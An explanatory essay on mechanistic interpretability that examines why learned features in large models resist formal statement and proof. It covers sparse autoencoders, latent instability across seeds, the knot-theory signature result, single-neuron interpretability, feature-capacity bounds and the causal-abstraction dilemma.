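# Why learned features in large models resist formal statement and proof

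## What is a learned feature, and what would a theorem about one need?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does well on a body of example data, and after that they normally stay fixed. A trained network is then as definite an object as a polynomial: the same input goes through the same multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and comes out as the same output. (The variety in a chatbot's replies comes in afterwards, when a program draws words at random from the probabilities that the network has computed.)

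Training produces the function but no explanation of how it works. The field of interpretability tries to supply one, and its mechanistic branch looks for it in the network's internal computations. Researchers in this branch identify structures inside a network and, based on experiments, give them names such as "pedestrian" or "deception". Mathematicians have proved almost nothing about what such a structure means in a large model, even though every number inside the model can be inspected.

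### What researchers find inside a network

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, called the layer's activation for that input. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often thousands. Researchers call a single entry a neuron. Language models first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and each layer produces one list per token. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to add to each token's list a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The network computes these weights separately for each text.

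A feature is a structure in these activations that researchers take to carry some property of the input or of the computation. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond strongly to several things with no evident connection. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the activation space. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, with some interference between them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even where there are enough neurons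 for every feature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to pull the overlapping directions apart. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_j$ is one of the directions, and $z_j(x)$ is how strongly that direction is active on $x$. In the simplest design, $z_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot a(x) + c_j)$, where training fixes $w_j$ and $c_j$, and $z_j(x)$ is zero for most inputs. A latent is a direction together with the rule for its strength. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

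A label of that sort records a correlation. To find out whether the feature affects the network's output, researchers intervene. They run the network, overwrite part of an activation midway (by setting a latent to zero, say, or adding a multiple of a direction), let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with the original. The same technique helps them find circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Some rival definitions are purely geometric.

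### An empirical science of formal objects

All this work is experimental, even though its object is already mathematical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field "the strange science" for this reason. A physicist observes nature and looks for a formalism to describe it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the complete formalism. The researcher can measure every quantity exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, but still has to make observations, form conjectures and try to refute them. The researcher must also posit features, much as physicists once posited subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people in the field mainly want to know why a network generalises as it does, rather than to prove theorems.

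That seems right as a description of current practice, but it isn't an argument against theorems. Experiments can't establish some of what people hope to get from interpretability. Barez and colleagues list two such uses: verifying that a model lacks some capability, and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs already tested. Both require claims about every input of some kind, and a proof would cover the inputs that even a thousand successful trials leave untested.

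### The four needs

A specification is a condition, written in a formal language, that determines which outcomes are correct. A proof is a finite chain of steps from definitions and accepted assumptions to a statement, with each step small enough to check against fixed rules. Programs such as Lean can check these steps.

A machine check covers only the formal statement. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean could not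 have caught the mismatch because it does not take prose as input. A learned feature's label is also prose, so Lean could not check whether the label matches the formal statement about the feature.

A theorem about a feature would need four things:

1. A defined unit. The statement has to pick out one mathematical object in one particular network: this neuron, this direction at this layer, this latent of this SAE.
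2. A formal condition for the unit's content. Whatever the feature is supposed to be about must enter the statement as a predicate or function with a definition, so that on any given input the label is either right or wrong.
3. A formal domain, meaning the set of inputs (or the probability distribution over them) for which the theorem holds. "Street scenes" and "ordinary English" are not sets until somebody specifies them.
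4. A derivation short enough to check.

The derivation must be short because checking every case can be infeasible even when the domain is finite. If the other requirements are met, running the network on every input in a finite domain would settle the claim. But the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, has more than 362,000 digits, so a proof by cases exists in principle but nobody will ever carry it out.

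### Two claims in logical notation

Take the claim "latent $j$ is active exactly when the image contains a pedestrian". In symbols:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad z_j(x) > 0 \iff \mathrm{Pedestrian}(x)$$

That is, for every image $x$ in the domain $D$, the strength of latent $j$ is above zero if and only if $x$ contains a pedestrian.

Now take "this direction grows with the size of the token's number". Suppose that a language model's vocabulary has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999. The model's first step is to look up a fixed list of weights for each token, called its embedding. Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the token for $n$, and $v$ for the direction. The dot product $v \cdot e(n)$ measures how far the embedding reaches along $v$, and the claim becomes:

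$$\forall m, n \in \{0, \dots, 999\}:\quad m < n \implies v \cdot e(m) < v \cdot e(n)$$

| Claim | Symbol | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | $\forall$, $\iff$ | Defined, by ordinary logic |
| Pedestrian | $z_j(x)$ | Defined, by the weights of the network and the SAE |
| Pedestrian | $> 0$ | Defined, once "active" means "above zero" |
| Pedestrian | $D$ | Undefined |
| Pedestrian | $\mathrm{Pedestrian}(x)$ | Undefined |
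| Number | $\forall$, $\implies$ | Defined, by ordinary logic |
| Number | $\{0, \dots, 999\}$ | Defined, as a list of 1,000 numbers |
| Number | $m < n$ | Defined, by the order of the whole numbers |
| Number | $e(m)$, $e(n)$ | Defined, as weights of the model |
| Number | $v$ | Defined, once somebody writes down its entries |
| Number | $v \cdot e(m) < v \cdot e(n)$ | Defined, by arithmetic |

The difficulty with the pedestrian claim is entirely in defining its last two symbols, $\mathrm{Pedestrian}$ and $D$. Annotators can decide case by case whether a woman on a billboard, a man pushing a bicycle, or four pixels of coat behind a van counts as a pedestrian, but their answers give a finite list of labelled pictures rather than a definition. We could let $D$ be the set of all possible pixel arrays, which is well-defined. But nearly all of those arrays look like static, so the claim would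 then depend on what $\mathrm{Pedestrian}$ should mean for static.

The number claim is a different matter. Because order carries over from one pair to the next, 999 comparisons between neighbouring numbers are enough. Each needs a few thousand multiplications, and since a computer stores every weight as a finite binary fraction, it can do the sums exactly. The whole proof takes well under a second. If one neighbouring pair is out of order, the claim is false, and that is a theorem too. (In a real model the strict version would quite likely fail somewhere, and one would then prove something weaker, such as a bound on how many pairs are out of order.)

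It is so easy because the number is a property of the token itself, rather than of anything the token refers to. If the claim were instead "grows with the quantity the text is about", the pedestrian problem would return, since a 7 may be a price, a bus route or part of a telephone number. In layers after the embeddings, the activation depends on the whole text, so the domain has to be a huge set of texts.

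### Value, meaning, effect and unit

Even the number theorem would not establish whether the model uses the direction $v$ for anything. People make four kinds of claim about a feature, often without distinguishing them: what value it takes on a given input, what it means, what it causes, and that it is the network's own unit rather than a convenient way for researchers to divide up the activations. Evidence for one of these claims supports the others less than it seems to.

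Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point with a ladder of causal questions taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If a simple classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable at that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the edit has an effect under the conditions tested. That result does not establish that the edited activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's refusals).

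Joshi and colleagues are equally strict about SAEs. Training an SAE yields a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training activations well, but it does not guarantee that the set is unique. An automatically written label may predict when a latent is active on new text without describing what the latent does, and such labels can score well even on random structure.

The four kinds of claim also differ greatly in what it takes to prove them. A claim about a value can be proved by calculating the value. A claim about the effect of one edit on one input can be proved by running the edited network and comparing the result with the original. A general claim about effects needs a domain and a formally defined outcome, such as "raises the probability of the token *no*" rather than "refuses." Claims about meaning lack the predicate they need. Claims about the network's own units need a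 criterion for what makes a unit the network's own, and successful steering does not provide one. Barez and colleagues observe that a direction that controls refusal may be just one of several structures in the model that carry it. Someone who had proved the number theorem would still need an argument about effects and another about units to conclude that "this is how the model represents magnitude."

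### A theorem about knots

Machine learning has already led mathematicians to theorems, and the best-known case can look like a counterexample to all these difficulties. It concerns knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Topologists describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. One invariant, the signature $\sigma(K)$, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as the volume of the space around the knot, come from that space's hyperbolic geometry. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

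Davis (2021), in the critical review *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, describes how mathematicians computed about a dozen geometric invariants for 2.7 million knots and trained a plain network, with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, to predict the signature from them. The network was right 78% of the time, so some relation had to exist. They then calculated how sensitive its output was to each input. It was most sensitive to three: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number $\mu$, and a real number $\lambda$, which together describe the shape of a torus around the knot. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, $\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$. A plot showed that the signature was close to half the slope. The slope alone predicted the signature with the same 78% accuracy as all the invariants together.

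Their first conjecture was that the gap between $2\sigma(K)$ and the slope is at most a linear function of the volume. Several large datasets supported it, and it was false: they managed to build counterexamples out of braids of a special form. The corrected statement is a theorem. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot $K$,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

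where $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, the injectivity radius, measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, prove it by cutting that space into a limited number of tetrahedra, building from them a surface with the knot as its edge, and applying an older theorem that computes the signature from any such surface.

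Every symbol in this theorem is defined, the domain is all hyperbolic knots, and people can read the proof. The theorem does not refer to the network or depend on its weights. *KAN* (2024) tried a different type of network on the same problem, and its predictions of the signature depended mostly on the real part of $\mu$, whereas the original network's depended mostly on the imaginary part. This difference between the networks is real but has no bearing on knots.

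Commentators disagree about how much credit the network deserves for the theorem. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes the theorem as perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory, comparable to the four colour theorem in computer proof. Davis argues that machine learning was used in two of the eleven steps and that conventional statistics would probably have sufficed. Davis's view seems stronger, because there were twelve inputs and only three were relevant.

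Davis grants the network a larger part in the other half of the 2021 project, which concerned a 1980s conjecture called combinatorial invariance. Under this conjecture, certain polynomials attached to pairs of permutations depend only on the shape of an associated graph. Sensitivity analysis of a trained network pointed to one class of edges in these graphs, although the network had never received the edge labels. From this clue the mathematicians found a way to decompose the graphs, and proved that one particular decomposition always yields the polynomial. Whether every such decomposition does was still open in May 2026, when *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) settled a related conjecture for a standard class of them. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released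 an AI-written manuscript with a claimed proof of combinatorial invariance itself. The paper studies a refinement of the conjecture that remains open. These theorems and conjectures are all about permutations and graphs.

A separate theorem, about the knot network's own features, would be easier to state than the pedestrian claim. The network's inputs are a dozen real numbers, and a range of allowed values for each gives a domain. The slope is an explicit formula in three of the inputs. For example, the claim "On every input in this range, neuron 41 of the second layer stays within 0.1 of a particular increasing function of the slope" has a defined unit, a formal condition and a formal domain, so only the derivation is missing. Davies and colleagues had no reason to look for one, because they were studying knots and no longer needed the network once they had the slope.

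## Can a feature be picked out precisely?

In the claim about the knot network, "neuron 41 of the second layer" picks out one number in one network. Claims about large models more often concern directions, subspaces or SAE latents. These can also be defined exactly, but it is harder to justify choosing one over a slightly different one, and researchers who repeat the search often find different ones.

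### Neurons, directions, subspaces and latents

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that is updated from layer to layer. "Neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's list separately. The MLP multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The neurons are the entries between the two multiplications, and each one adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

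The network's arithmetic distinguishes these neurons from other directions. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces every negative entry with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the axes before this step and rotating them back afterwards would generally give a different result. Researchers call axes like the MLP's a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such step, so apart from some details of normalisation, one can rotate its axes and adjust the matrices on either side without changing the function. Treating a neuron as a feature assumes that what the network represents lines up with the MLP's axes.

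A direction can be any vector, for example the weights of a classifier trained on labelled activations. Treating features as directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that models store features linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this hypothesis in two. The first half is that an activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each scaled by the feature's value. The second is that a dot product with some fixed vector recovers each value. The vector that writes a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. Suppose a two-neuron layer writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat-value 3 and happy-value 2 gets the activation (5, 2). The dot product with (1, −1) returns 3, the correct cat-value, whereas the dot product with cat's own writing vector returns 5. So "the cat direction"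 is ambiguous unless it is specified as the writing vector or the reading vector.

Some features may need more than one dimension. If a model placed the days of the week around a circle, the natural choice of feature would be the plane containing the circle, which any two independent directions in it would define equally well. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, argues that most work in the field could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, and that a failure of linearity would be much more serious. A subspace is no harder to specify in a theorem than a direction, but choosing one means assuming which dimensions belong to the feature, for example that it includes these two and not a third.

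An SAE latent comes out of a training procedure. In the simplest design, training adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| a(x) - b - \sum_j z_j(x)\,d_j \Big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\sum_j z_j(x)$$

with the same symbols as before and every $d_j$ of length 1. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with the constant $\alpha$ setting the balance. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and instead keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each input, setting the rest to zero. Either way a latent has a reading vector (the $w_j$ in the rule for its strength) and a writing vector $d_j$, and both are plain lists of numbers once training ends. But neither term refers to anything that the network's later layers do with the activation. Whoever treats a latent as the network's feature is assuming that cheap reconstruction and the network's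 own organisation coincide.

### Splitting and absorption

SAE latents can fail to match features in two well-known ways. In splitting, a single latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for "starts with the letter L" that may fail to activate on "lion" when the SAE also has a latent for that token.

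The training objective favours this. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out an idealised model in which the general direction $d_{\text{L}}$ and the specific direction $d_{\text{lion}}$ are at right angles. If both latents have strength 1 on "lion", together they contribute $d_{\text{L}} + d_{\text{lion}}$ to the reconstruction, with an activity penalty of 2. One merged latent, with direction $(d_{\text{L}} + d_{\text{lion}})/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $\sqrt{2}$, contributes exactly the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41, and it uses one active latent instead of two. The L latent then no longer fires on "lion".

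"Starts with L" is a formal condition on a token's spelling, unlike "contains a pedestrian". Yet the statement "this latent is active exactly when the token starts with L" would be false in such an SAE because the latent is inactive on "lion", so the problem here is only with the latent.

### Same data, different seeds

If SAEs uncovered units that were already there, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because an SAE's latents come in no particular order, they used a standard algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, making the total cosine similarity as high as possible.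 Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They paired the latents once by their reading vectors and once by their writing vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. At least one unshared latent was meaningful. It had a clear and accurate label, abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but no counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

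Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They again used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but applied it only to the writing vector. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and roughly 8% were still unstable with 10 billion tokens.

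Stability depends a good deal on the design of the SAE. At a comparable level of activity, SAEs with the simple activity penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found the simple design more stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. They were still reproducible as a group, in that the directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable latents also summarised those of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run settles on different axes for the same region.

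Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by building artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the plane itself. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient to make latents unstable, but they add that it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. In GPT-2, the shared region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole activation space. One can define such a subspace exactly, but it is far less specific than a unit with a name like "deception".

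The cosine threshold of 0.7 may also be too loose, since it counts vectors about 46 degrees apart as a match. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so such a match isn't due to chance, but a theorem about one vector wouldn't automatically hold for the other.

### Three ways for two latents to be alike

Both studies match latents by their vectors. Suvorikova and colleagues compare three measures of similarity for latents $j$ and $k$ from two SAEs at the same place in a model:

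$$S_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad S_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}, \qquad S_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}$$

Decoder similarity, $S_{\text{dec}}$, compares the writing vectors. Activation similarity, $S_{\text{act}}$, compares how strongly the two latents are active on the same inputs, so it depends on which inputs one averages over. Causal similarity, $S_{\text{caus}}$, compares the latents' effects, where $e_j(x)$ is the change in the model's output when one subtracts $z_j(x)\,d_j$ from the activation.

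They prove with two examples that the first two measures place no constraint on each other, even for SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. In the first, every activation is a positive multiple $z$ of one direction $g$. One latent is active when $z \le 2$ and another when $z > 2$, and both write along $g$. The reconstruction is exact and $S_{\text{dec}} = 1$, but the latents are never active together, so $S_{\text{act}} = 0$. In the second, every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. Both latents have strength $z$, but one writes along $g_1$ and the other along $g_2$, so $S_{\text{dec}} = 0$ and $S_{\text{act}} = 1$.

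Splitting produces intermediate cases. Suppose a latent in one SAE has strength 1 on 100 tokens, 80 in English and 20 in French, and is silent elsewhere. A second SAE replaces it with an English latent and a French latent that write along the same direction. A latent's energy is its average squared strength, so this is an 80/20 split by energy. The original and the English latent are active together on 80 tokens, which gives

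$$S_{\text{act}} = \frac{80}{\sqrt{100 \cdot 80}} = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$$

and the same sum for the French latent gives $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$.

| Pair | $S_{\text{dec}}$ | $S_{\text{act}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original and English | 1 | 0.89 |
| Original and French | 1 | 0.45 |
| English and French | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, all three count as the same feature by decoder similarity. Only the English latent matches the original by activation similarity. Both calculations are correct, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one defines "same".

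Causal similarity can diverge further. When the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map $J$, causal similarity equals $S_{\text{act}}$ times the cosine of the angle between $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$. Two writing vectors with a decoder similarity of 0.98 can share a large component and have small, opposite components along a second direction. If $J$ erases the shared component, only the opposite ones remain, so the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions.

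These constructed examples don't show how often real latents behave this way. Li (2026) measured this in two image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a latent, separately removed its best match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair succeeded if the second change differed from the first by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs succeeded, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's size. No pairs succeeded when Li shuffled the matches. The reading and writing vectors together predicted whether a pair would succeed, with an error rate of at most 3.4% in any setting. In practice, the geometry is a good guide to which latents are interchangeable, though in some settings most matched pairs are not.

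### The case for single neurons

This might be a reason to go back to neurons, which don't depend on a second network's random seed. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and the field largely agreed. Several studies in 2026 have reopened the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

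The boldest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published in October. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, most apparent mixtures are a single idea that branched into related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

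*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, provides more of the evidence. The researchers switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in each run of a related model, and its loss (average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

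In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

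In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the 1.7% and 90% figures as directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Cammarata partly agrees, acknowledging that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as "one thing".

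The evidence that neurons are more readable than people thought in 2023 seems good, but it helps with proof less than one might hope. Neuron 2,760 is as well defined with five unrelated functions as with one, so the dispute is only about how to label it. A label that fits the strong activations, or 99% of cases, still fails as a statement about all inputs. Nanda told the Hindustan Times something similar, that one may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture.

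### How many features fit in a layer

One recent theorem avoids labels altogether. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function from texts to numbers, and ask how many neurons a layer needs to store $m$ of them linearly. They assume that at most $k$ features are non-zero on any one text, with values between −1 and 1. The layer has $d$ neurons, the columns of a matrix $A$ are the writing vectors, and the columns of $B$ are the reading vectors. The requirement is

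$$\big|\,(B^{\top}\! A\,y)_i - y_i\,\big| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ and every allowed list of values } y$$

so that each reading comes out within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. They prove that some multiple of $k^2 \log m$ neurons is enough and that, provided $m$ is large enough, some multiple of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ is necessary. The multiples depend only on $\varepsilon$.

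The first half has a short proof. Suitably chosen random vectors of length 1 have pairwise dot products all smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. If $m$ such vectors are each used to both write and read one feature, a reading picks up interference from at most $k$ other features, each less than $\varepsilon/k$, so the total error stays below $\varepsilon$.

For the second half, Garg and colleagues use the fact that $B^{\top}\! A$ has $m$ rows but rank at most $d$. An older theorem shows that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry. This applies to every large enough group of features, so each such group contains an interfering pair. A counting argument then shows that at least $2k$ features interfere with the same feature, and at least $k$ of them push its reading in the same direction. A text whose only features are $k$ of these breaks the bound.

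Because the upper bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles it. Doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. With nonlinear reading, a multiple of $k \log(m/k)$ neurons suffices, so linear reading needs substantially more. The theorem also shows that each reading vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' writing vectors, but the writing vectors can be close together, as "cat" and "happy" were above. The usual picture of superposition as many nearly perpendicular directions therefore needs correcting.

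This theorem is real progress on superposition as a mathematical possibility, but it is about which matrices exist and leaves open whether training ever finds them. It holds for any $m$ functions, including ones nobody would think of as concepts.

### Which units could a theorem be about?

A feature can be specified precisely as a neuron, a direction, a subspace or an SAE latent, if one gives enough detail. A neuron requires a layer and an index, and a direction requires its entries and whether it is used for reading or writing. A subspace requires a basis. A latent requires the complete weights of its SAE, so a theorem about a latent is a theorem about the model and the SAE combined. Such a theorem could be rigorous, but it would not apply to the latents of an SAE trained from a different seed.

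Fixing the weights doesn't settle whether a latent is the network's own unit. Part of that claim can be stated precisely: "a fresh training run yields a latent within 46 degrees of this one with probability at least 0.95." Reruns can provide evidence for this. If a latent chosen in advance reappeared in all of 95 runs, we could be 95% confident that its true recurrence rate is above about 97%. A proof would be much harder, because the SAE's training objective has many local optima and the seed influences which one a run ends in. Even with a proof, the latent might recur only because the activity penalty favours it, and an SAE of another size might split it.

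Neurons can be picked out more precisely, because the nonlinear step fixes their axes regardless of what anyone trains afterwards. That makes them the network's units of arithmetic, but not necessarily its units of representation. More than one algorithm may also fit the same neurons.

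## Does a network fix a single reading of its internals?

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and its activation is $p + q$. If we count the neuron as on when its activation is at least 1, it computes "$p$ or $q$". If we count it as on only when its activation is 2, it computes "$p$ and $q$". Both descriptions fit the weights. Larger networks allow far more choices of this kind, so knowing every weight may not be enough to determine which algorithm a network runs.

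### Matching a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, where an algorithm is a chain of variables that leads from an input to an output. The network must produce the same outputs as the algorithm, and the two outputs must still agree when somebody changes an intermediate variable of the algorithm and makes the corresponding change inside the network.

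Researchers often test this on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", a language model should continue with "Ann". One algorithm for the task uses a single intermediate variable $v$ to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. In the mango example, $v$ is "second". If we overwrite it with the value from "Carl and Dana bought a kite. Carl gave it to", $v$ becomes "first" and the algorithm outputs "Bob".

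To make the same change in the network, we have to know which part of an activation stands for $v$. An alignment map $\varphi$ supplies this. It is an invertible function that re-codes the activation $h$ at some layer into new coordinates, some of which belong to $v$. Write $b$ for the base text and $s$ for the source of the new value. The intervention takes $v$'s coordinates from the source and all the others from the base, then undoes the re-coding:

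$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi_v(h(s)),\ \varphi_{\text{rest}}(h(b))\big)$$

The remaining layers run on $h'$ as usual. The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of text pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[\,N(h') = A(b,\ v \leftarrow v(s))\,\big]$$

Here $N(h')$ is the network's top answer after the swap, and $A(b, v \leftarrow v(s))$ is the algorithm's answer on the base text with $v$ overwritten. Researchers train $\varphi$ by gradient descent to raise this score, a method called distributed alignment search.

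### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

The definition puts no limit on how complicated $\varphi$ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer. (They prove that this holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, if the weights are real numbers.)
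3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits into the network, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

With one variable at one layer, the proof amounts to building $\varphi$ as a lookup table. No two texts share an activation, so $\varphi$ can send each text's activation to a pair of codes, one for the value of $v$ and one for the text itself. A swap combines the source's code for $v$ with the base's text code. If $v$ has the same value in both texts, the result is the base's own pair, so $\varphi^{-1}$ returns the base's activation and the network answers correctly by assumption 5. If the values differ, no text has the resulting pair, so we can choose where $\varphi^{-1}$ sends it. We choose an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and assumption 3 ensures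 that such an activation exists. Only countably many pairs arise, so there are enough activations to give each pair its own.

In the example, the answer "Bob" is stored in $\varphi$. All the network contributes is some activation or other that makes it output "Bob".

The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and trained a reversible neural network to serve as $\varphi$. On indirect object identification, they reached 100% agreement with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer $\varphi$ gave near-perfect agreement throughout training.

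These maps worked on texts that Sutter and colleagues had held back from training, but agreement was low when those texts used different names.

### What a linear map assumes

Most researchers who use distributed alignment search restrict $\varphi$ to a rotation of the axes. Let the rows of $W_v$ be the new axes that belong to $v$. The swap then simplifies to

$$h' = h(b) + W_v^{\top} W_v\,\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

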